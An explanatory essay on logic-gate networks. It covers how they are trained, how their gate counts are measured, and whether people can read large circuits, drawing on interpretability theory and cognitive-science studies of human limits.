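# Why logic-gate networks become harder to read as they grow, and whether any size limit keeps them readable

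## Logic-gate networks and how their size is counted

A logic-gate network is a machine-learning model made entirely of logic gates, the small units (AND, OR, XOR and so on) that engineers also use to build computer chips. Unlike an ordinary neural network, which multiplies and adds using many decimal values called weights, a logic-gate network has no weights once it is trained. It passes a string of ones and zeros through several layers of gates and counts the ones that come out, and every step could in principle be written out by hand.

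That openness has raised the hope that people might understand these networks in a way they cannot understand ordinary ones. But a person can see every step without understanding the whole, and the whole seems to become harder to understand as the circuit grows.

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, introduced the training method on which later work builds. Their aim was speed rather than interpretability, and their networks processed more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core. They bring up interpretability when reviewing earlier work, where they mention a group that had argued for small logical networks in patient care. The other attraction is low energy use. Fieldhouse and Tang (2026), in *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, laid out a digit-reading network as a chip in simulation and estimated that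 it would process 41.8 million images per second on about 84 milliwatts. Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, show more interest in interpretability. They list difficulty of interpretation among the faults of ordinary neural networks and print diagrams of the circuits their training produced.

### Bits, gates and circuits

The input to a logic-gate network must first be converted to bits, which are values of either 0 or 1. For small colour photographs, Petersen and colleagues compared each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a brightness of 0.6 becomes the bits 1, 1, 0. A person can still say what each of these bits means. The second, for example, means that the spot is more than half as bright as it could be. Bits deeper in the network may not have a meaning that a person can state.

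A logic gate takes one or two bits and returns one bit by a fixed rule. AND returns 1 when both inputs are 1, and OR returns 1 when at least one is. XOR, short for "exclusive or", returns 1 when exactly one input is 1. NOT takes a single bit and flips it. A truth table lists a gate's output for every possible input. Two bits have four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11), and the output for each can be 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible two-input rules. With the inputs in that order, the outputs are 0, 0, 0, 1 for AND and 0, 1, 1, 0 for XOR.

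*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) sorts the sixteen gates into four variants of AND, four variants of OR, XOR and its opposite, two constants that each return a fixed bit regardless of the inputs, and four pass-throughs that copy or flip one input and ignore the other. Only the first ten combine their inputs, which matters a good deal when counting gates.

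A circuit consists of gates connected by wires that carry the output of one gate to the input of another. Its gate count is the number of gates in it, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to an output.

### The one-bit adder

Adding one column of two binary numbers makes a good first circuit. Three bits come in: the two digits *a* and *b*, and the carry *c* from the column to the right. Their total is 0, 1, 2 or 3, which in binary is 00, 01, 10 or 11. The right-hand digit of that total is the sum digit for this column, and the left-hand digit is the carry into the next one. Five gates do the job:

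1. x = a XOR b
2. sum = x XOR c
3. y = a AND b
4. z = x AND c
5. carry out = y OR z

| a | b | c | x | y | z | sum | carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
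| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

XOR adds two bits and drops the carry, so x is the digit that *a* and *b* make on their own, and the second XOR adds *c* to it. The other three gates compute the carry. y is 1 when *a* and *b* are both 1, and z is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and the incoming carry *c* is also 1. The final OR outputs 1 if either y or z is 1.

The gates y and z can never both output 1, because y requires both digits to be 1 and z requires exactly one. Replacing the final OR with an XOR would therefore leave the sum and carry columns of the table unchanged. Even with five gates, different circuits can compute the same function, and the gates alone do not determine which description of them is the natural one. The adder's depth is 3, because its longest path runs through x, z and the carry.

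### How training picks the gates

The adder's designer knew the table it had to match, but nobody has such a table for recognizing a seven in a picture. Petersen and colleagues therefore use training data to choose the gates. They arrange units in layers and give each unit two inputs, drawn at random from the layer before. This wiring stays fixed, and training changes only which of the sixteen rules each unit applies.

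Models are usually trained by gradient descent, which slightly changes a model's adjustable numbers in the direction that reduces its errors. This requires quantities that change smoothly, but bits and the choice among sixteen gates both change in jumps. The method makes both smooth. It replaces bits with numbers between 0 and 1, treated as probabilities, and each gate with a formula for the probability that its output is 1 if its inputs are independent. AND becomes *ab*, OR becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*, and XOR becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, these formulas give the ordinary truth tables.

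For the choice of gate, each unit has sixteen adjustable numbers, w₀ to w₁₅. A function called softmax turns them into sixteen positive shares that add up to 1, and during training the unit returns the average of all sixteen gates, weighted by these shares:

$$a' = \sum_{i=0}^{15} p_i \, f_i(a_1, a_2), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{w_j}}$$

Here f_i is the smooth version of gate number i, a₁ and a₂ are the unit's inputs, and p_i is the gate's share.

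Rüttgers and colleagues give a small example of such a unit. Its shares are 0.4 for the gate that copies its first input, 0.3 for the gate that copies its second, 0.3 for OR, and almost nothing for the other thirteen gates. (Values of w of about 0.29, 0 and 0 produce these shares if the rest are far below zero.) Suppose the inputs are 0.8 and 0.5. The copying gates return 0.8 and 0.5, and OR returns 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9. The unit's output is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.74.

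Suppose a slightly higher value for this output would reduce the model's error. Raising w_i changes the output at a rate of p_i(f_i − a′), which is +0.048 for OR, +0.024 for the first copying gate and −0.072 for the second. Gradient descent therefore raises w_i for OR and the first copying gate and lowers it for the second. Over many thousands of such steps, most units settle on a single gate.

When training ends, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest share. This can select the wrong gate. In the example, the gate that copies the first input has the largest share, 0.4, but on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 the blended unit returns 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closer to OR (0, 1, 1, 1) than to the copying gate (0, 0, 1, 1). Rüttgers and colleagues propose learning the four truth-table entries directly, with four numbers per unit instead of sixteen, and rounding each entry to the nearer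 bit. In the 2022 experiments on handwritten digits, reducing each unit to one gate lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so it is often harmless, though Rüttgers and colleagues found it more damaging in deeper networks. This step happens before anyone uses the network, so a person who reads the final circuit is reading the model that runs, not an approximation to it.

*Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) still describes the sixteen-way choice as the standard method. Random wiring is less firmly established, as some researchers, including Wang, Mao and colleagues in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026), now let training choose the connections as well as the gates.

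### Votes at the output

Petersen and colleagues assign each class a large group of final gates, and the class whose group outputs the most ones is the answer. For example, a network that sorts pictures into ten classes and has 1,000 final gates would have 100 for each class. They advise against using only one gate per class because a gate returns only 0 or 1, so two classes that both got a 1 would be tied.

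"Vote" is a natural but loose word for a final gate's output, because each final gate belongs to one class and can only add to that class's total or leave it unchanged. Kresse, Yu and Lampert (2025), in *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks*, call the result a majority vote, though the class with the largest total wins even without a majority.

No single gate stands for "this is a seven". *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 networks for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had between 800 and 6,400 final gates per class. Since every gate has two inputs, a final gate in a six-layer network depends on at most 2⁶ = 64 input bits, through at most 63 gates including itself. A person might work out what one such fragment does, but the network's answer depends on totals over thousands of them. If 412 of the final gates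 for "three" output a one and 405 of those for "eight" do, no single fragment decided the answer.

Not all the votes carry information. Some final gates always return 1. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes these as a fixed bias towards certain classes, so they provide no evidence about the picture. The votes also depend on how the network was trained. During training, the method divides each class's total by a number called the temperature, which controls how much confidence a lead of a few votes expresses. Brändle and colleagues found that with a temperature of 1, many final gates were stuck at 0, stuck at 1, or switching in step with one another. When they deleted final gates at random, accuracy in low-temperature networks fell unevenly, which suggests that the answer depended on particular gates. At a temperature of 100, the gates' behaviour was more varied and accuracy fell smoothly. The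 temperature has nothing to do with the task, but it affects whether a reader should look for a few important votes or expect the evidence to be spread thinly across all of them.

Counting the votes on a chip also takes gates. Fieldhouse and Tang use a tree of adder cells, some of which compute the same table as the five-gate adder above. The tree is the only part of the network whose purpose is known in advance, because a person designed it.

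### Four ways to count gates

The simplest measure of size is the total number of gates, which is the number of layers times the number of gates in each. Six layers of 8,000 gates make 48,000. The designer chooses this number before training, so it measures the network's capacity, not how much of that capacity the network used. Some papers list it under "parameters", which can mislead because each gate has sixteen adjustable numbers during training. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) explicitly reports the size of a layer of *w* gates as *w*, although the layer has 16*w* trainable parameters.

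A count of active gates leaves out constants, which output a fixed signal, and pass-throughs, which act as wires. It can therefore be much smaller than the total number of gates. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024), every gate starts training with a share of about 90% for copying its first input, so it remains a pass-through unless training shifts it to another function. Definitions of an active gate vary. Miotti and colleagues exclude only the two gates that copy an input unchanged, so their count includes constants and NOTs.

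Pruning removes gates that do not affect the output, such as those whose results no later gate uses. Wang and colleagues combine this with the previous step by dropping constants and pass-throughs, absorbing each NOT into a neighbouring gate, and then discarding everything with no path to the output. Kresse and colleagues take the further step of merging gates in the same layer that give the same output for every possible input. To prove that two gates match, they use a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any input makes a logical formula true. Their totals still include constant gates, which Wang and colleagues remove.

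The final count is taken after the circuit has been rewritten by logic-synthesis software, which chip designers use to replace groups of gates with smaller equivalents. *RENESIS* (2026) gives a small example in which a six-gate circuit with a duplicated AND and a double NOT shrinks to three gates. Rewriting usually gives the smallest count. Unlike a pruned circuit, though, the rewritten circuit may contain gates that training did not choose.

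The table shows what these steps did to particular circuits.

| Counted by | Circuit | Before | After | What went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | Rules of the Game of Life, a grid simulation | 3,199 | 336 | Gates that copy an input unchanged |
| Miotti and colleagues | Checkerboard pattern | 22 | 5 | Gates with no path to the output |
| Wang and colleagues | Small MNIST network of the 2022 design | 48,000 | about 27,000 | Constants, pass-throughs, unconnected gates |
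| Kresse and colleagues | Network for small photographs | 32,058 | 31,897 | Gates that duplicate another |
| Petersen and colleagues (2024) | Large MNIST network | 3,216,128 | 697,758 | Whatever synthesis software could remove |

The count also depends on which types of gate are allowed. Many synthesis tools convert a circuit into an And-Inverter Graph, which has only two-input ANDs and represents NOT as a mark on a wire instead of a gate. *DAG-aware Synthesis Orchestration* (2023) defines the size of such a graph as its number of ANDs. An XOR then takes three gates, and the five-gate adder becomes seven ANDs even with careful sharing. *Inverter Redistribution through Self-Dual and Self-Anti-Dual Function Transformation* (2026) points out that a single function has many structurally different graphs, so there is no one correct graph to count. Circuits with equal counts can also take up different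 amounts of hardware area. In the cell library that Fieldhouse and Tang used, an XOR takes up twice the area of a NAND (an AND with its output flipped).

The large MNIST network in the last row of the table shows how much published gate counts can differ. It had 697,758 gates after rewriting, but the comparison table in the same paper lists 1.27 million. The difference is probably the vote counter, which would add about 574,000 gates, at roughly seven for each of the network's 82,000 or so final gates. The same comparison table lists 384,000 gates for a network from 2022, but that figure counts all the network's gates, with none removed, and leaves out the vote counter.

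Wang and colleagues tested a reconstruction of the large network and put its size at 11.8 million gates, or 6.2 million after pruning. This differs from the original figure of 3,216,128 both because the gates were counted differently and because the reconstruction appears to be four times as wide. The layer plan in the 2024 paper gives 12,563 gates per unit of width, so 3,216,128 gates corresponds to a width of exactly 256. But the paper's list of settings gives this network a width of 1,024, which looks like a slip. A width of 1,024 yields 11.8 million gates if the fixed OR gates between the layers are left out.

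## What it means to read a circuit, and the argument that only small ones can be read

The number of gates in a circuit does not determine how hard it is to read, partly because "reading" can mean several things. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) describes networks of this type as interpretable by construction because they consist of real logic gates, so people can interpret their decisions directly. Interpreting a circuit could mean working out what it does with one particular input, knowing the rule it applies to every input, or knowing what its wires stand for in the world. A person can have any one of these abilities without the others, even when the circuit has only four gates.

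### Four gates and three abilities

Suppose a clinic decides which patients to refer to a specialist using the four gates that compute the carry in the one-bit adder. Input *a* is 1 if the patient is over 50, *b* is 1 if the patient smokes, and *c* is 1 if the patient has high blood pressure.

1. x = a XOR b
2. y = a AND b
3. z = x AND c
4. refer = y OR z

For a 60-year-old non-smoker with high blood pressure, the inputs are 1, 0 and 1. Then x is 1, y is 0, z is 1, and the clinic refers the patient. Anyone with the truth tables for AND, OR and XOR can do this, so the circuit is traceable, meaning that a person can work out its output for a given input by hand, gate by gate.

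A circuit is readable if a person can learn its rule well enough to predict the output for a new input without going through the gates. The clinic's rule is to refer anyone with at least two of the three risk factors, and someone could trace many patients through the gates without noticing it.

The gates make this rule a little harder to see. Age, smoking and blood pressure each affect the output only when exactly one of the other two is present. But blood pressure enters later, and a reader who notices this condition only for blood pressure might conclude that the clinic gives it less weight. A person could also learn the rule without seeing the gates, by trying all eight input combinations on the chip.

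The same four gates could decide whether a motion passes on a committee of three. If the inputs and output had no labels, a person could still trace the circuit and state its rule, "at least two out of three", without knowing whether it concerned patients or votes. A nurse at the clinic might have the opposite problem, knowing what every input means but not how the circuit combines them.

A named signal is a wire whose meaning a person knows and can name, such as "age over 50". The clinic's inputs and output are all named signals, but x is an awkward case because it is 1 for patients who are over 50 or smoke but not both, a category no doctor is likely to need. Making the first gate an OR would change what x means without changing which patients the clinic refers.

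Li, Fan and colleagues give a much larger example in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (2026). They converted DistilGPT2, a small language model trained to sort tweets into four emotions, into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with some adders and comparators. They followed the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", which included a crying emoji, through the circuit. At the last stage, 73 yes-or-no conditions held for this tweet, and each added or subtracted votes for the emotions. Sadness beat joy by 1,909 votes. The three strongest conditions contributed 471 of these, so about three quarters of the lead came from the other 70 conditions and any fixed head start.

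One of those three conditions was that part of the circuit had selected a piece of text in a state that Li and colleagues call *s*ₐ. The emoji was in that state because of a rule with five conditions, which refer to other states, also named by letters. Li and colleagues can roughly interpret one of these states from its members, which include "cry", "miss", "dep" (as in depression) and "xiety" (as in anxiety). So a reader can follow this decision and roughly name some of the signals, but is still far from knowing how the circuit sorts tweets in general. Writing down the whole circuit takes 47.9 million bits, most of them for a table of input words.

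A circuit's signals may also have more than one good interpretation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny neural network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR. They then searched for every part of the network that could compute XOR alone, and for every way of reading those parts as logic gates. Many parts computed XOR perfectly, and each part had several readings that fitted equally well.

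A logic-gate network removes some of this ambiguity because its gates are known, but some remains, as the wire x shows. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether such ambiguity matters. One option they consider is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation let people predict or control the model. Readability, as defined above, requires only prediction.

### Lipton's and Creel's distinctions

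Lipton (2016) divided up the subject in a similar way in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishing three forms of transparency. Lipton also complained that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant.

Lipton's "simulatability" applies to the whole model and, in the strictest sense, means that a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton also describes it as being able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Stepping through the clinic's circuit only traces its calculations, whereas contemplating the whole circuit at once is close to knowing its rule.

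Lipton also points out that a decision tree, a branching chart of questions, may have a huge number of nodes even though any one case passes through only a few of them. A person could therefore easily work out a single prediction from a tree that was far too big to understand as a whole. Logic-gate networks offer much less of a shortcut, because the network evaluates every gate for every input. Someone tracing by hand can skip some gates (once one input to an AND is 0, the other does not matter), but they cannot follow one branch and ignore the rest.

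"Decomposability" means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Each calculation in a logic-gate network is a gate, which is easy to explain, but the signals between the gates may be hard to explain. Lipton also warns that intuitive explanations of parts can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, for example, vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

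Finally, "algorithmic transparency" concerns the training method. For some simple models, training provably reaches a unique solution. The usual method for logic-gate networks has no such guarantee, and because it starts from random wiring, two runs will generally produce different circuits. But a person can read the clinic's four gates without knowing how the clinic arrived at them.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) approaches the problem from the philosophy of science, starting with computer programs. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, including what the hardware did and what data went in.

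For the clinic's circuit, functional transparency is knowing the rule "at least two out of three". Structural transparency is seeing that y is true for patients who are over 50 and smoke, while z is true for those who have one of these factors along with high blood pressure. Run transparency is knowing what the chip actually did when it ran. Tracing the circuit by hand shows only what the chip should have output, which is usually but not always what it did output. In Creel's example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons. Creel argues that a person can have any one of the three kinds of transparency without the other two.

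Creel also explains why being able to trace a program is not enough to make it transparent. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a human to examine each step. Creel replies that the problem is size and complexity, not speed, because checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime. Even a reader with unlimited time might not understand how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result.

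Tracing a single case doesn't help much either. Creel notes that by that standard, a program might count as transparent merely because one of its paths was easy to follow, such as one that leads straight to an error message. Tracing every case would be better, but the number of cases doubles with each input bit, and 20 bits already give more than a million. Creel adds that a map of the parts is of little use when the parts are "tiny, simple, and numerous", as in a deep neural network. The same problem applies to logic gates, which are even simpler.

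### An exchange about size

Caleb Biddulph made the hopeful case for logic-gate networks on the forum LessWrong, using the example of the checkerboard circuit from Miotti and colleagues, which has five useful gates. Biddulph wrote that a person given some time to study a network like this could in principle understand "literally everything about how the network works".

Biddulph compared the circuit with an ordinary neural network trained on the same problem. Researchers could probably work out roughly what the neural network does, but this would take much longer, and their explanation would not account for all of its behaviour. They could never be quite sure that the unexplained part did nothing important. Logic-gate networks leave no such unexplained part at any size, which seems to be a real advantage.

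One forum commenter replied that logic-gate networks, simply because of their size, are not much more interpretable than neural networks. Both can have millions of nodes, so researchers would have to study either kind at a higher level of abstraction.

Another commenter linked to Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), which argues that logical models look readable mainly because people have put labels such as "rain" on their parts. Biddulph replied that labels are one important part of interpretability and causal connections are another. Biddulph accepted that knowing the connections is nearly useless without labels, but said that having both is much better and that sparse, exact connections are easier to understand.

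That is a reasonable answer about labels, but it doesn't address the objection about size. If someone correctly labelled every wire in a network of a million gates, the reader would have a million true statements about how one named signal depends on two others, and would still need a way to avoid going through them all.

A comment under Wentworth's post suggests how both sides could be partly right. If two unlabelled models solve the same problem, one with 5 parameters and the other with 5,000, the smaller is obviously more interpretable. If they have a trillion and a quadrillion instead, the smaller may still be more interpretable in some sense, but nobody can read either. A logic-gate network could likewise be easier to read than the neural network it replaces and still be much too hard.

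Biddulph also proposed experiments, including one that would distil small neural networks into logic-gate networks, that is, train the logic-gate networks to imitate the neural ones, to see whether this made them easier to interpret. Suh and Jha have since done this kind of distillation on 20 classification tasks with tabular data, and report performance improvements of up to 15%. They assess the results by accuracy, number of gate operations and model size, but not by whether people find the distilled networks easier to interpret, which was Biddulph's question.

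### The argument in five premises

The objection about size can be written out as an argument:

1. A person can understand each gate by itself.
2. Reading the whole circuit takes work that grows with the number of gates.
3. A person can do only a limited amount of this work.
4. There is no much shorter description of the circuit that is still faithful to it.
5. Useful networks have more gates than a person's limit allows.

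Therefore, people cannot read useful networks.

The conclusion applies to reading a circuit, which is different from tracing one picture through it. At five seconds per gate, a person would need about 67 hours to trace one picture through a network of 48,000 gates, and about 1,760 hours, or most of a working year, for 1.27 million gates. This would be tedious and the person would probably make mistakes, but it is possible. At the end they would know only how the network had classified that one picture.

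**Premise 1** is hard to deny if understanding a gate just means knowing its truth table, though experiments could still count against it, for instance if people often got XOR wrong even in isolation. The premise is more doubtful if understanding a gate includes knowing its purpose, since nobody can tell from an XOR alone why the clinic's circuit has one. But showing that premise 1 is false would not help anyone who hopes to read large circuits, because reading them would only be harder if people couldn't understand single gates.

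**Premise 2** would be doubtful if reading time depended mostly on something other than the gate count, and there is some reason to suspect that it does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small circuits for particular tasks, extracted from language models in which most of the weights are zero, and calls circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". The researchers studied circuits for three tasks by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, so the result does not show how the work grows with size. A proper test would time people reading many circuits that vary in gate count and arrangement.

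In the same work, the researchers read a circuit that counts brackets and used what they learned to find an input that fools the model. The circuit averages a signal over the text, so the signal gets weaker as the text gets longer. They might have traced many ordinary inputs without suspecting a problem.

**Premise 3** is surely true of one person working alone, and experiments can measure roughly where the limit lies. It is less clear whether tools, practice and teamwork could keep raising it. Large computer programs are a natural test, because many people share the reading and the programmers have named the parts, but one of Creel's examples is not encouraging. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model in two standard software packages. Comparing the outputs exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, although both packages were in common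 use.

**Premise 4** looks weakest. A circuit that adds two 64-digit binary numbers can consist of 64 copies of the five-gate adder, or 320 gates. Yet "it adds" completely describes what the circuit does, and a reader who understands how one column passes its carry to the next also understands how the circuit does it. Refuting the premise for a trained network would require finding a description like this and showing that it gives the same outputs as the network. Biddulph also proposed encouraging such descriptions during training by getting networks to reuse groups of gates.

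Short descriptions are easy to find if they do not have to be faithful. Creel discusses LIME, a program that explains a single decision by listing a few factors, such as sneezing, headache and a lack of fatigue for a diagnosis of flu. Doctors can use this list, whereas a record of every step in the computation would be useless to them. But the list does not describe how the diagnostic system works, and it may not hold for the next patient.

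*eXpLogic* (Wormald, Koblah and colleagues, 2025) introduces a comparable tool for logic-gate networks. It produces saliency maps, which show the input patterns that activate particular functions in the network. The method relies on knowing each gate's type, so exact gates do make explanation easier, but the maps would be unnecessary if looking at the gates were enough to explain the network.

Similar accuracy doesn't make a simpler model a faithful description of a circuit either. Li and colleagues' tweet circuit classified 66.5% of test tweets correctly, and a model that just adds up a weight for each word piece got 64.0% right. The second model is much easier to read, but the two could well be wrong about different tweets.

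It is also difficult to show that no short description exists. Synthesis software can show that a circuit is hard to reduce to fewer gates, but a description such as "it adds" does not refer to gates at all. If researchers fail to find a short description of a trained network, there may be none, or they may lack the right concepts. The results from Méloux and colleagues do not support the premise either, because a reader who wants to predict the outputs needs only one faithful description, even if there are several.

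**Premise 5** is false if it covers every useful network, because some useful tasks need very few gates. A clinic could use a rule like "at least two out of three", for example. The premise is more plausible for tasks such as recognizing pictures. For handwritten digits, *LILogic Net* (2025) lists earlier networks ranging from 18,000 gates with 95.8% accuracy to 1.27 million gates with 99.35% accuracy.

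Whether these are too large depends on a limit that nobody has stated precisely. Lipton admits that a "reasonable" amount of time is subjective, but suggests that the limits of human cognition narrow the uncertainty to several orders of magnitude. That could be the difference between 50 gates and 50,000. All the digit networks on that list are far above the lower figure, but some are below the higher one.

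## How much logic a person can follow

Lipton's range of several orders of magnitude is too wide to settle whether anyone could read a network of 18,000 gates. Experiments should narrow it. Psychologists have measured how much people can keep in mind, and computer scientists have timed people working through rules, decision trees and circuit diagrams. Their figures run from about four to several thousand, mainly because the studies measured different abilities.

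### What fits in mind at once

The best-known estimate is George Miller's, from 1956, that people can hold about seven items in working memory, the short-term store for whatever they are thinking about. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) reviewed a large body of experiments and concluded that most adults can hold only three to five items when they cannot rehearse or regroup them.

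An item in this sense is a "chunk", which can be as large as the person's knowledge allows. Someone who knows binary can split 10110110 into 1011 and 0110 and remember it as 11 and 6, while someone who doesn't has to remember eight separate digits. We can't convert Miller's seven or Cowan's four into a number of gates, because to an engineer a five-gate adder and a 320-gate adder are each one chunk.

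Researchers sometimes treat these figures as size limits anyway. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) presents a rule-learning program designed to use few features, partly on the grounds that people can process only 7 ± 2 entities at a time. Using fewer features may well help, but the 7 ± 2 limit is about memory, and people reading a printed rule don't have to memorize it.

A more relevant limit is how many variables a person can follow when they change one another's effects. Halford, Baker and colleagues tested this in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005) by asking people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on a second, that dependence varied with a third, and so on. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. The researchers concluded that the limit is about four.

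The clinic's referral rule has three variables of this kind, since blood pressure matters only for patients with exactly one of the other two risk factors. A rule with six such variables would be over the limit if the reader had to consider them all at once, but often the reader doesn't have to. For example, in the rule "output 1 if an odd number of the 64 inputs are 1", the effect of each input depends on all 63 others, yet anyone can apply the rule by checking the inputs one at a time and remembering whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Halford and colleagues deliberately chose problems that people could not easily split up like this.

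Writing intermediate results on paper extends the same trick. A person adding two 64-digit binary numbers by hand has to think about only three bits at a time, the two digits in the column and the carry. Tracing a gate requires only two bits and a rule, and the person can write down the result and forget it. Working memory therefore doesn't limit the size of a circuit that someone can trace. It also doesn't limit the size of a circuit they can study, provided they can split it into pieces that each involve only a few things.

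But readers who work on paper still have to find the split themselves. Someone who writes down the value of every wire in a network of 48,000 gates has 48,000 bits to make sense of, and runs into the limit of four again when trying to see how they work together.

### Which rules are hard to learn

In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000), Jacob Feldman studied what makes a logical rule hard to learn. Participants learned categories from examples of what did and did not belong, and the categories covered 41 logically distinct types of rule. Feldman reported that difficulty rose in direct proportion to the length of the shortest formula that expresses the rule with AND, OR and NOT. Length counts every mention of a feature, so "a AND (b OR a)" has length 3, but it simplifies to "a", which has length 1.

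The one-bit adder illustrates how far this measure can depart from a gate count. Its carry is 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1, which takes five mentions:

(a AND (b OR c)) OR (b AND c)

Its sum digit is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. Without XOR, that takes ten:

(a AND ((b AND c) OR (NOT b AND NOT c))) OR (NOT a AND ((b AND NOT c) OR (NOT b AND c)))

The order is reversed if we count gates. The sum digit takes two gates and the carry takes four, because XOR counts as a single gate. If Feldman's law holds, the sum digit is about twice as hard to learn as the carry, even though it takes half as many gates.

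The law itself is shaky. Ronaldo Vigo found in 2006 that some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest ones, and that with the corrected lengths, the law no longer predicted the order of difficulty in a classic set of six rules. Feldman's participants also learned from examples, whereas someone reading a circuit can see the gates. And a reader who thinks of "an odd number of ones" may find the sum digit easy. Still, a gate count depends on which gates the designer allows, and we have no reason to expect human effort to depend on that choice.

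A person who tries out inputs instead of reading the gates can miss part of the rule. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind it by proposing other sequences. The rule was only that the numbers go up. People find this surprisingly hard, presumably because they propose sequences that fit their first guess, such as 3, 5, 7, and the experimenter keeps saying yes. Someone who suspected that the clinic refers patients over 50 who smoke might test a dozen older smokers, get a 1 every time and never find out about blood pressure.

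### Working through a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran a large experiment on something close to tracing, reported in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930, leaving out those who failed a simple addition question or admitted to not really trying. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability) and a neural network with just three hidden units. Worksheets for the regression and the neural network spelled out the arithmetic line by line.

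Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. Then one input value changed, and they had to give the new answer. For the regression and the neural network, they could look back at their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

| Model | Right about the first input | Right about the changed input | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
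| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would produce scores of about 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last, so fewer participants followed the logic than these scores suggest. If the answers of those who lost track were no better than guesses, only about half the participants traced the tree correctly, and about a fifth traced the neural network correctly.

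The question about the changed input is closer to reading than to tracing, because it asks people to predict an output without repeating every step. For the neural network, participants got 54% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They had just gone through every calculation in a model with only three hidden units, but as a group they showed no sign of knowing how a small change to the input would affect the output.

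Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performed. In their example tree, reaching an answer takes 17 operations after five questions and 32 after ten. Participants took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy clearly fell for decision trees but showed no clear trend within the other two types of model. Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, and some spent more than half an hour on one. The researchers therefore suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations.

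That figure of 100 may not be a size limit, because only the neural networks were that large. As the researchers point out, participants may have struggled with the type of model rather than its size. An operation could also be a multiplication of two decimals, which is harder than an AND.

Logic gates are easier steps, but small error rates compound. If a person gets each gate right 99% of the time, the chance of tracing 100 gates without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9%, they could trace 1,000 gates with the same chance of success, but would still have practically no chance with 48,000. The odds are somewhat better than this because some wrong bits don't affect the output. Two people could also trace the circuit separately and compare results, which would catch most of the errors. Mistakes therefore make tracing more work, but they don't set a firm limit.

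Computer programs have more recognizable structure than gates do, but people still make many mistakes when reading them. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) reports an experiment in which people predicted the output of programs, some of which the researchers had obfuscated, or deliberately made harder to follow. Only 36.5% of 600 answers were right. The figure was about 40% for ordinary programs and 31% for one of the obfuscated versions. The researchers suggest that obfuscation removes patterns people use as shortcuts, such as recognizable loops, and forces them to simulate the program step by step. A logic-gate network has few such patterns to begin with.

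Seeing a model's calculation can even make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people models that estimated property prices from two or eight features, with the workings visible or hidden. Across experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people predicted the model's output best when they could see the workings and there were only two features. But people who could see the workings were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. These models only multiplied up to eight numbers by weights and added the results, so a circuit diagram with hundreds of gates could well be more distracting.

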